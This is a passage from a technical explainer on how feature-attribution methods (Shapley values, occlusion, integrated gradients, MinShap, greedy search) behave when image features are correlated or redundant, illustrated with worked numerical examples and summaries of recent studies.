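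Filling a masked region with a generative model approximates the conditional convention. If only a car's rear wheel is hidden, a good model fills in a wheel, and the classifier's output hardly changes. A grey fill leaves the car without a wheel. Two studies of the same network can therefore disagree about whether two patches are redundant solely because they filled the masked regions differently. The choice of fill is easy to miss. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 evaluation of sensitivity and attribution methods, notes that some methods require the user to specify a baseline while others set one internally, so the two kinds effectively address different questions.

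### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which convention gives the right attribution. One side wants attributions that are true to the model, and so prefers to change a feature without letting the others hint at its value. The other side wants them true to the data, and so prefers the conditional distribution. The Shapley values of three functions at the image (1, 1), with r = 0.9, show what separates them:

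| Function | Zero baseline: x_1, x_2 | Conditional expectation: x_1, x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2x_1 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| 2x_2 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 |

The argument for being true to the model is based on the second row. The function 2x_1 does not depend on x_2, but x_2 receives a conditional score of 0.9. A developer using conditional scores to check whether a classifier relies on a watermark would wrongly conclude that it does, merely because the watermark accompanies something the classifier uses. The zero-baseline scores match the function's weights.

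One argument for being true to the data is that the zero baseline requires running the network on unrealistic images. At r = 0.99, an image with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 has an x_2 about seven standard deviations from its expected value given x_1. A nonlinear network's output on such an image may be an accident of training, and an explanation based on it describes behaviour that no real image would elicit. Conditional scores avoid these images. They also suit a scientist who uses the model to study the world and wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome, regardless of which ones a particular network uses.

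Conditional scores also have a practical drawback, because they require an estimate of the conditional distribution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (Salih, 2024) reviewed methods that adapt explanations to collinear features and found only seven papers in three databases. Several of these methods estimate conditional distributions, and Salih warns that they depend heavily on the quality of the sampler, which is hard to guarantee in high dimensions. For photographs, the sampler is itself a large trained model, and its errors affect the explanation.

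The review also states that when two collinear features both relate to the outcome, only one of them gets a high score from SHAP, a widely used family of approximations to Shapley values. The first row of the table is a counterexample. Under the zero baseline, the scores are unequal because the network uses the two features unequally.

Model-based scores are better for determining what a trained network uses, because conditional scores barely distinguish a network that uses x_1 from one that uses x_2. The weakness of model-based scores is that they depend on the network's output for unrealistic images. Repeating the measurement with several fills, and trusting only the results that hold for all of them, reduces this weakness without introducing the data's correlations into the scores.

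### Permuting a feature and retraining without it

The same split appears in two older measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the examples and records how much the error rises, without retraining the model. Leave-one-covariate-out importance retrains the model without the feature and records how much the error rises. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, describe the first as measuring how sensitive the predictions are to the feature and the second as measuring how necessary the feature is.

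In linear regression, shuffling a standardized feature x_i with coefficient β_i raises the squared error by 2β_i², because the prediction changes by β_i times the difference of two independent values. Retraining without x_i raises the error by β_i²(1 − R_i²), where R_i² is the share of x_i's variance that the other features predict. The retrained model can use those features to make up for that share, so it loses only the rest. This increase equals β_i² divided by the variance inflation factor.

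| Correlation of two features | Permutation | Leave one out and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2β² | β² |
| 0.9 | 2β² | 0.19β² |
| 0.99 | 2β² | 0.02β² |

Bladen and colleagues derive formulas for any number of equally dependent features and likewise conclude that collinearity does not affect permutation importance once the features are standardized, while leave-one-covariate-out importance shrinks as collinearity increases and tracks the t-statistic of the regression. The leave-one-covariate-out formula depends on a conjecture about how the retrained model redistributes the removed feature's coefficient. They derived the conjecture by assuming that the importance is proportional to the t-statistic, then found that simulated values matched it closely. For two features, the formula agrees with the direct calculation above.

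Permutation importance is unaffected by collinearity here only because a linear function has the same slopes everywhere. Shuffling produces rows in which two nearly identical features have opposite values, and a nonlinear model may predict anything for those rows. For random forests, Bladen and colleagues explain that each split in a tree uses one variable, so correlated predictors with a shared effect are strong candidates for early splits, and permutation then overstates their importance.

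Retraining an image classifier once for every patch takes a lot of compute, and it measures which patches the task requires. If the original classifier relies only on a car's front wheel, a retrained version can use the rear wheel instead and lose almost no accuracy. This shows that the front wheel isn't necessary for recognizing cars, but not that the original network could recognize them without it.

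### When retraining changes the ranking

If correlated features leave several functions equally good, training the same architecture again may change which feature ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. Earlier impossibility results, such as those of Bilodeau and colleagues, concern a single fixed model, whereas this one concerns the set of models that training could have produced. It involves three requirements on a ranking of features:

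- It is faithful to a model if feature j stands above k whenever the model's importance score for j is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model in the set.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem's premise is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the set of models contains one for which j has the higher score and another for which k does. This is called the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features higher, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it places j higher for every model, including the one for which k has the higher score. The ranking is not faithful for that model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

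The conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise, so the main question is whether the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold when two features play identical roles in the data, because exchanging the features inside a trained model yields a second model with the same average error and the two importance scores swapped. This works for a fully connected network, whose input connections can be exchanged freely, and for a vision transformer with a learned position vector for each patch, where swapping two position vectors has the same effect as swapping the patches. A convolutional network generally doesn't allow such a swap because it applies the same filters everywhere. Patches in real photographs also rarely play identical roles. The premise may still hold for these patches, but establishing that requires training several networks.

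Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, checked a computer-readable version of the proofs. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that the premises describe real networks.

Their empirical evidence comes mostly from XGBoost, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, with SHAP scores averaged over a dataset. In a medical dataset on breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between training runs, close to the maximum possible of 50%. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped in only 2%. High correlation therefore leads to frequent swaps only when the features also matter about equally.

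For the survey, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. Because one unstable pair is enough, a dataset with many features has many more chances to be counted, and the result does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the survey's power, the chance of detecting a 10% disagreement, with about 60% in some places and 32% in others.

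In a smaller test with 20 small fully connected networks trained on the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. SHAP's random sampling could have caused some of this instability, but when one fixed network was explained 20 times, only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining. For XGBoost, part of the 37% came from changing the test data between runs, and with a fixed test set the figure fell to 23%.

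The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over many trained models and report near-ties as ties. Averaging over 25 models reduced disagreement within correlated groups to below 1% in the synthetic data, but the averages still disagreed about 30% of the time on the two tumour measurements. An average over several networks describes the typical result of a training procedure, so a developer who has to explain one deployed network still needs an attribution for that network.

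For image classifiers, this preprint provides an argument and a warning but little measurement. Its data are mostly tabular, and its scores describe whole datasets. The only image task in its detailed tests used XGBoost on 64-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones, where 572 of 2,016 pixel pairs were unstable.

### Retraining on gridded data

Krell and colleagues used data that more closely resemble images. They generated artificial maps that imitate anomalies in sea surface temperature, on a grid of 18 by 32 cells, 460 of which are ocean. The target for each map was a sum of 460 separate functions, one per ocean cell, so the target function had no interactions and the correct attribution of every cell was known. They made nine datasets with increasingly strong correlations between cells, and trained ten fully connected networks on each dataset with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000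 training examples, for a total of 360 networks.

They compared heat maps from SHAP and from the gradient multiplied by the input with the correct attribution. Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement. With 1,000 training examples, the average even rose at first, perhaps because correlated maps are easier to learn from. But stronger correlation increased the spread, so some heat maps matched the correct attribution closely and others matched it badly. With a million examples, the spread almost vanished because the networks had enough data to find the true function.

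A wide spread could mean that the networks had learned different functions or that the attribution methods had become less accurate. Krell and colleagues favour the first explanation, because two tests of whether the scores match the network's own behaviour gave steady results as correlation increased. The tests change cells individually or in random groups, which breaks the correlations, so they support this explanation only indirectly. It does fit the other result, that the spread shrank as more data ruled out the alternative functions.

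When the ten networks gave similar attributions for a map, those attributions also tended to be close to the correct one, so disagreement among a few retrained networks can serve as a warning when the correct attribution is unknown. Scoring blocks of cells instead of single cells substantially reduced the variation between networks. This is expected from regression, where the total effect of a group of correlated variables can be estimated more precisely than each variable's share. But a larger block's score is more stable partly because it doesn't show which cells within the block matter. These experiments also used fully connected networks that predict a number, so the size of the effects does not transfer directly to photographs.

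### Suppressor variables

Correlated features do not always duplicate each other. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model clean up another feature that does. Suppose s is the signal that determines the class and n is an independent disturbance, such as uneven lighting. One patch shows the object under that lighting, x_1 = s + n. A patch of blank wall shows only the lighting, x_2 = n. The best classifier computes

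f = x_1 − x_2 = s

The classifier needs the wall, even though the wall is independent of the class. With s = 1 and n = 0.5, the zero baseline gives x_1 a score of 1.5 and x_2 a score of −0.5. The conditional convention doesn't remove the problem. If s and n are standardized normal variables, x_2 alone leaves the expected output at 0, but adding x_2 to x_1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. The Shapley value of x_2 is the average of these two gains, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125.

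Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. The score correctly describes the function, which subtracts x_2, but it misleads a developer who takes a highlighted region as evidence that the region indicates the class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cite work that counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a condition that popular attribution methods violate. They also stress that suppression is usually harmless or helpful, whereas reliance on an accidental cue can fail as soon as the cue disappears. A developer can't distinguish these two cases from a heat map alone.

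### The watermark experiments

Clark and colleagues set out to test how much a feature's information about the class affects its score. An influential earlier study had found that a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and had taken this as a sign that the network relied on the watermark. To see what such a highlight means, they placed a translucent watermark at a fixed position on photographs of cats and dogs, 4,800 of each, and prepared three versions of the dataset:

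- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry the watermark, so it indicates the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each class carries it, so it says nothing about the class but could act as a suppressor where it covers the animal.
- In the third version no image carries it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, five for each of five random splits of the data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones, so they used the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

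The researchers then computed heat maps with integrated gradients and four other methods that pass signals backwards through the network. They divided the average absolute score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. The ratio was about 2 for all three groups of networks when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network at all, gave similar results.

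Suppression does not explain this pattern, because it would have produced higher scores for the watermark in the balanced networks than in networks trained without watermarks, and the scores were lower. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly follow salience, meaning brightness and sharp contrast in the test image. A second experiment, which changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles, supported this conclusion for all methods but one.

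They also repeated the watermark experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that bright pixels had low numbers. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same, but three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, now tended to give the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so if the baseline stays at zero, inverting the scale brings a bright watermark's pixel values close to the baseline. The watermark still raised the importance scores under the other two methods, so the pixels' numerical values only partly explain the results.

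The experiments used one type of network, ran each method with its default settings, and left out methods that search over masked subsets. Taking absolute values also erased the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. More importantly, a high score in a network that never saw a watermark in training isn't necessarily false. Those networks fell from 0.90 on clean test images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark disturbed their output. The ratio of scores doesn't measure how much of the highlighting this disturbance justifies. Comparing each network's output on the same photograph with and without the watermark would measure the disturbance directly.

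## Redundant features: why each looks unimportant alone

If two patches show the same cue, covering one may leave the classifier's output unchanged, because the other still shows it. A user who tests patches one at a time will then conclude that neither matters, although covering both would change the prediction. Patches a and b in the five-patch example behave this way.

### Three scores for the same five patches

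| Patch | Occlusion | Shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| d | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Removing a and b together lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4. This loss of 0.6 is twice the largest occlusion score in the table, but a and b each have an occlusion score of zero.

All of these numbers are correct, but each score measures something different. Occlusion measures the drop from removing one patch while keeping the others, which is zero for patch a. The "shown alone" column gives the gain from adding a patch to an empty image, which is zero for patch c because c has an effect only when d is present. The Shapley value averages a patch's gain over all orders of adding the patches. Patch a adds 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before b and nothing in the other half,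 so its average is 0.3.

The gain from showing a patch alone is its own Harsanyi dividend, while occlusion adds up the dividends of all sets that contain the patch. For a, occlusion gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. It subtracts the whole overlap once from a and again from b, while the Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each.

The best set of three patches is c, d and either a or b, which scores 0.9. None of the three rankings selects it. Ranking by occlusion selects c, d and e, which score 0.4. Ranking by the score of each patch alone selects a, b and e, which score 0.7. The Shapley ranking selects a, b and either c or d, which score 0.6.

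Tests that evaluate a heat map by removing features have the same problem. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if a network computes an OR of two active inputs, whichever input is removed first looks useless in such a test.

### Gradients where the output is saturated

To compute gradients, the example needs a rule for partly faded patches. Let x_a and x_b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and let the shared cue contribute

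0.6 × (x_a + x_b − x_a x_b)

This matches the original rule whenever both values are 0 or 1. The gradient for a is 0.6 × (1 − x_b). In the actual image x_b = 1, so the gradient for a is zero, and by symmetry so is the gradient for b. The contribution is saturated because either patch alone supplies all of it, so a small change to the other has no effect. Integrated gradients avoid this by also taking gradients at faded images. When both patches are at level t, each gradient is 0.6 × (1 − t), which averages 0.3 over the path, the same as the Shapley value.

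Gradients of the probability are also small when the classifier is confident, even without redundancy. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, a factor of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This factor shrinks the gradients of all patches equally, so their ranking stays the same, and explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids it. Redundancy removes only the gradients of the copies, which changes the ranking, and this can happen even when explaining the logit.

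### Three ways to use two copies of a cue

The five-patch classifier needs either copy of its cue, but a network could use two copies in other ways. These three rules all return 0.6 when both copies are visible and 0 when neither is:

| Rule | Occlusion: a, b | Shown alone: a, b | Shapley: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a only | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| Adds both copies | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
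| Needs either copy | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 |

When every training image shows both copies, the images do not determine which rule the network learns, as with other strongly dependent features. Masking each copy separately shows which rule a given network has learned.

Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.3 whether the network adds the copies' contributions, needs only one copy, or needs both. Occlusion would give each copy 0.6 if the network needed both. But occlusion alone cannot distinguish two interchangeable patches from two patches the network ignores, because it gives zero to all of them. Comparing each patch's occlusion score with its score when shown alone distinguishes all of these cases.

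### Image experiments with planted duplicate cues

In experiments with artificial data, some networks relied on one of two cues and others could use both. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with objects at the centre and the edge. It used only the objects at the edge, which were enough for it to classify every training image correctly.

Zhou and colleagues found the other outcome in a dataset from a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, where the background always matched the label, dog or bird. Adebayo and colleagues had found that a network trained on these pictures was accurate on backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct heat map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together, so a heat map that highlights the animal would not be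 wrong for this network. This result shows that the network does not rely only on the background, but it does not show whether the network adds the evidence from the two cues or needs only one of them. Accuracy measures only whether the output is on the right side of a threshold, and one cue may be enough for that even if the network adds both.

A planted duplicate can also be the absence of a feature. Suppose every positive image has a watermark at the top edge and every negative image has one at the bottom edge. Either edge alone reveals the label, so a network could classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty. Zhou and colleagues accept scores at both edges because a test that accepts only the edge with the visible watermark would reject a correct heat map for such a network.

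Zhou and colleagues remove the competing cues so that they know which features a network must be using. They keep each label with probability r and otherwise flip it, so any classifier that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r. They then alter part of each image according to its new label. At r = 0.5 the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a network that is nearly always right must be using the alteration.

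They applied this to photographs of similar bird species, using blur, brightness changes, hue shifts, pixel noise and watermarks, and trained 100 networks. About 70 exceeded 95% test accuracy. For these networks, a method should place nearly all of its attribution within the altered region, but none of the five tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its absolute scores inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A competing cue elsewhere in the image cannot explain this failure. Redundancy remains within the region, however, because a hue shift may be visible throughout it and the network may need only one part. The test can therefore check the region's total score but not how a method distributes it within the region.

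### Credit dilution and crowding out

Splitting credit among copies causes two kinds of ranking error. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.6 if at least one copy of a cue is visible, plus 0.25 for patch g and 0.15 for patch h. The Shapley value divides the 0.6 equally among the copies. The last three columns give the score from keeping only the one, two or three highest-ranked patches:

| Copies of the cue | Shapley value per copy | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
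|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The best possible scores for one, two and three patches are 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, however many copies there are. With two copies, the duplicates crowd out g. They take the top two places and together score only 0.6, although one copy and g would score 0.85. With three copies, credit dilution lowers each copy's value to 0.2, so the strongest cue in the image ranks below g. With five copies, the cue also falls below h, and the top two patches score less than half of the possible 0.85.

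Both errors are likely in photographs. If fur fills 30 patches and any one of them is enough to provide a cue worth 0.6, each patch gets a value of 0.02. The map may then mark the animal faintly and something less important brightly. Smaller patches dilute the value further, so the fur's apparent importance also depends on how finely the user divides the image.

Adding up the scores of the copies works here, where the total stays at 0.6, but fails when the cue interacts with another feature. Suppose the classifier returns 1 if a partner patch is visible together with at least one of m copies. The copies receive credit only in orders where the partner comes before all of them, which make up 1/(m + 1) of all orders. With one copy, the cue and its partner each receive 0.5. With nine copies, the partner receives 0.9 and the copies together receive 0.1, although the output depends on the cue as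 much as before.

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, looked for such effects in a trained network. They started from a classifier with two informative features, added two random linear combinations of these features and two columns of noise, and trained a network of the same design on the larger table. Summing the SHAP scores of the columns did not recover the original values. But retraining may have changed the learned function as well as how SHAP divides the credit, and the experiment does not separate the two.

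Another option is to score a group of related pixels as one unit. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) argue that each group, such as the pixels of one object, should ideally get a single Shapley value, but note that the number of possible groups is exponential. They instead score neurons inside the network, each of which responds to a group of correlated pixels, and then trace the most important neurons back to the image. In tests that removed the least important pixels first, this worked considerably better than applying the same scoring methods directly to pixels. They suggest that the treatment of correlated pixels may explain the improvement, but they did not vary the correlation to test this.

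### The redundancy lemma

Axiotis and colleagues formalize the problem for integrated gradients. They call t features redundant if the output depends on them only through the largest of their fade levels, as with the maximum of x_a and x_b. They prove in a lemma that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all t features the same score. They conclude that someone could replicate the top-ranked feature until its copies push all other features out of the top places.

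The classifier with patches g and h shows that this works only when there are few enough copies. If the original feature scores A and the next best scores B, each of t copies scores A/t, which is above B only when t is smaller than A/B. Here A/B is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. Two copies therefore fill the top two places, as Axiotis and colleagues say, but three copies all drop below g, and the ranking fails through dilution instead.

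Integrated gradients split the credit equally between exact copies only by convention. The method fades all features in at the same rate, so exact copies are tied along the whole path, and the maximum has no gradient at a tie. Software that sends the whole gradient to one of the tied inputs, as implementations of max pooling commonly do, gives one copy 0.6 and the other 0. If the copies are not exact and b reaches only 0.98 when a reaches 1, a is larger at every point on the path and receives the full 0.6, whereas the Shapley values are 0.306 for a and 0.294 for b. Under the smooth rule x_a + x_b − x_a x_b, integrated gradients also give 0.306 and 0.294. The way a network combines partly faded-in copies therefore determines whether integrated gradients share the credit or give it all to one copy.

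A companion lemma limits the gap between a feature's integrated gradients score and its gain when shown alone. For a smooth function, the gap is at most half the maximum absolute value of the sum of the feature's mixed second derivatives with the other features. In the smooth rule for a and b, the mixed second derivative is −0.6, so the limit is 0.3, which equals the actual gap between 0.6 and 0.3. In the terms used here, these second derivatives measure interaction, since they depend on the function and not on any dataset, though Axiotis and colleagues describe them as correlation between variables.

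Their solution is to select one copy, keep it visible and recompute the other scores, which then fall to zero for the remaining copies.

### A lower bound for one score per feature

Perhaps a better scoring method could avoid these errors while still giving one number to each feature. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove that for some simple functions no such list of numbers can be right about all subsets. They study networks whose output is by construction a sum of contributions from parts of the input, but the argument applies to any list of scores α_i. For each subset S they define two errors:

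insertion error = | v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of α_i |

deletion error = | v(N) − v(N without S) − Σ over i in S of α_i |

The total error is the sum of the errors over all subsets. Linear programming can find the scores that minimize it, and the minimum error is a lower bound on the total error for any list of scores.

For two copies of a cue worth 0.6, a short calculation gives the bound. The total insertion error is

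|0.6 − α_a| + |0.6 − α_b| + |0.6 − α_a − α_b|

The first two terms without their absolute value signs, minus the third, always equal 0.6, so the total can never be smaller than 0.6. The scores discussed so far compare as follows:

| α_a, α_b | Total insertion error | Total deletion error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (occlusion) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.6 (shown alone) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.3, 0.3 (Shapley) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
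| 0.6, 0 (one copy only) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Splitting the credit between the copies and giving it all to one are equally good by this measure, so the bound does not determine whether an explanation should list both copies or only one.

The theorems in You et al. cover a product of d features (an AND) under deletion and a sum of two overlapping products under insertion. They do not address duplicate features directly, but the formula for the deletion error of an AND also gives the insertion error of d exact copies, because removing any non-empty set of features from an AND lowers the output by the full amount, just as adding any non-empty set of copies raises it by the full amount.

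They computed the minimum total error for 2 to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. For the AND, their fitted curve nearly doubles with each added feature. The number of subsets doubles exactly, so the average error per subset falls slightly. With two features the average is 0.25. At 20 features the curve gives a total error of about 185,000 for a score of 1, spread over 1,048,576 subsets, or about 0.18 per subset.

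You et al. also present the bound as a reason such networks perform poorly when they give each feature its own term. The bound doesn't directly establish this, because it concerns the masked versions of an image, and on the full image 0.3 + 0.3 reproduces the output exactly. They also use the word "correlated" loosely for the features, since the polynomials define interactions and involve no data distribution.

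Scoring groups of features removes the error completely. You et al. prove that for a polynomial with m terms, at most m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. The OR of a and b has three terms, and the groups {a}, {b} and {a, b} with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6 reproduce every subset score. These scores are the Harsanyi dividends again, so the number of groups grows just as quickly, and ten copies of one cue would need 1,023 groups.

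### When both copies should get credit

Duplicates among the top-ranked features are an error only if the user wants a small set that preserves the prediction, which Axiotis and colleagues state as their goal. They write that if the goal is instead to attribute the prediction to all features, redundant features should receive equal scores.

Suppose a hospital's X-ray images carry both a timestamp and a logo, and a network can predict cancer from either one. An explanation that lists only the timestamp is enough to account for the prediction. But if a developer then crops out the timestamp, the network will still predict from the logo. A list of both marks is therefore more useful for repairing the network.

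This justifies giving the features equal scores, but not dividing the credit among them. Ten equally useful marks that share a credit of 0.6 receive 0.06 each, and a user who ignores scores below 0.1 will miss all of them. To find every relevant patch, one could score each by its largest marginal gain over all contexts. In the five-patch example, this score is 0.6 for a and b, 0.3 for c and d, and 0.1 for e, and adding more copies would not reduce these values. However, the score can exaggerate a patch's importance, because a single strange masked image is enough to make it high.

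### MinShap: relevance and redundancy

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the Shapley value's average of a feature's marginal gains with the smallest of those gains. The method selects features for a whole dataset, so v(S) measures how well a model can predict the outcome from the features in S. The paper defines a feature as redundant if it adds nothing once all other features are known, even if it is informative on its own.

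They illustrate the difference with a chain in which X_1 influences X_2, X_2 influences X_3, and X_3 influences the outcome, with fresh noise of variance 1 at each step. The gain of a feature is the reduction in squared prediction error:

| Features already known | Gain of X_1 | Gain of X_2 | Gain of X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| only X_1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| only X_2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| only X_3 | 0 | 0 | – |
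| both of the others | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three features help predict the outcome and have positive Shapley values. Only X_3 has a positive minimum, because the other two add nothing once X_3 is known.

The minimum gain across contexts identifies redundancy correctly if null monotonicity holds, meaning that a feature that adds nothing to a set S also adds nothing to any larger set containing S. A feature with zero gain in even one context then has zero gain given all other features. The converse always holds, because the set of all other features is one of the contexts.

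Leave-one-covariate-out measures that last gain directly, by retraining without the feature. Zheng and Raskutti argue that this estimate is unstable when features are dependent, and that combining evidence from many orders makes the selection more stable. In four simulations with 20 features and 3,000 samples, the overlap between the sets selected in different runs was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-covariate-out, where 1 means identical sets. In smaller samples, MinShap missed more of the features that mattered, and leave-one-covariate-out did better.

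MinShap can also drop too many features on real data. On California house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept only income, latitude and longitude, while leave-one-covariate-out kept seven of the eight features. The prediction error with the three features was about 8% higher, so some of the features MinShap dropped were still useful.

The minimum works much worse when applied to the masks of a single image. In the five-patch example, the smallest gain of a is 0 because b may already be visible, and the same holds for b. Patch c adds nothing to an empty image but adds 0.3 when d is visible, which violates null monotonicity. Its minimum is therefore also 0, even though removing c from the full image lowers the score by 0.3. The same is true of d. Only e has a positive minimum, and keeping e alone gives a score of 0.1.

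Only the loss of c and d is a failure of the condition. Features a and b are copies, so each is redundant when the other is present, and the mistake is dropping both at once. Zheng and Raskutti define the set to keep one feature at a time, and say that it matches the smallest predictive set under standard uniqueness assumptions. Duplicates violate those assumptions because a set with a predicts as well as a set with b.

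For statistical prediction, Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from causal assumptions, including that the outcome does not influence any feature. In photographs, the outcome usually does influence the features, because the object in front of the camera produces the pixels. The suppressor example also violates null monotonicity, because the patch of blank wall is useless alone but useful next to the patch with the object. A zero minimum therefore doesn't establish that a patch is redundant, and a patch that is redundant on its own may still belong to a pair that the network needs.

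## Search along a path of growing or shrinking feature subsets

MinShap loses the shared cue in the five-patch example because it scores a and b separately and drops both. A search that changes the set by one patch at a time avoids this mistake. Once it has dropped a, b is the only patch left that shows the cue, so b stays. The sequence of sets it visits is a path. The Shapley value and integrated gradients can also be described in terms of paths.

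### Subsets, paths and marginal gains

Picture the 32 subsets of the five patches as the corners of a five-dimensional cube. An edge joins two corners whose subsets differ by one patch, and each of the 80 edges has one marginal gain. A path from the empty set to the full image crosses five edges, and there are 120 such paths, one for each order of the patches. The intermediate scores cancel, so the gains along every path add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 1.0 here:

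| Order | Gains along the path | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| b, a, c, d, e | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| d, c, e, b, a | 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0 | 1.0 |

Interactions appear as differences in a patch's gain between paths. Adding patch b raises the score by 0.6 before a is added and by nothing afterward, while adding patch d raises it by nothing on an empty image but by 0.3 after c. If two paths differ only in whether i or j comes first, the change in j's gain is exactly the pairwise difference Δ_ij(T), where T is the set of patches visible before either is added.

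The Shapley value averages each patch's gain over all 120 paths. Integrated gradients crosses the inside of the cube along its diagonal, where all patches have the same fade level. Both are one-shot methods, because they score every patch once and then rank them. Greedy search follows a single path and is adaptive, because it chooses each edge by comparing the gains at the corner it has reached.

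### Greedy search in both directions

Forward greedy search starts from the empty image and, at each step, adds the patch that raises the score most. In the five-patch example, adding a or b first raises the score by 0.6, adding e raises it by 0.1, and adding c or d leaves it unchanged. Suppose the search breaks the tie in favour of a. It then adds e, the only patch that still raises the score. At the third step, b adds nothing because a is already visible, and c and d add nothing because each raises the score only when the other is visible. The search has to pick one of the three arbitrarily, and the score stays at 0.7 whichever it picks.

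Backward greedy search starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose removal lowers the score least. Removing a or b doesn't change the score, so suppose the search removes a. Removing e then lowers the score least, by 0.1, and leaves b, c and d with a score of 0.9. Next, the search has to remove either c or d, which leaves b and the other patch with a score of 0.6. The pair b and e would score 0.7, but the search can't reach it because it has already removed e.

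| Patches kept | Best possible | Forward greedy | Backward greedy | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 or 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

No single order of the patches reaches the best score in every row, because the best pair (e and one copy of the cue) is not part of the best set of three (c, d and one copy of the cue). A heat map ranks the patches in one order, so every heat map of this classifier misses the best set for at least one size.

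A complete run in either direction needs n(n + 1)/2 subset scores, or 19,306 for an image of 196 patches. When a few patches are enough for the prediction, forward search can stop early, whereas backward search has to remove nearly everything first. The advantage of backward search is that it starts from the full image, where c and d are both visible, so their joint effect counts from the first step.

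### When greedy search has a guarantee

A subset score is submodular if a feature's gain never grows as the set grows. For any sets A ⊆ B and any feature i outside B,

v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)

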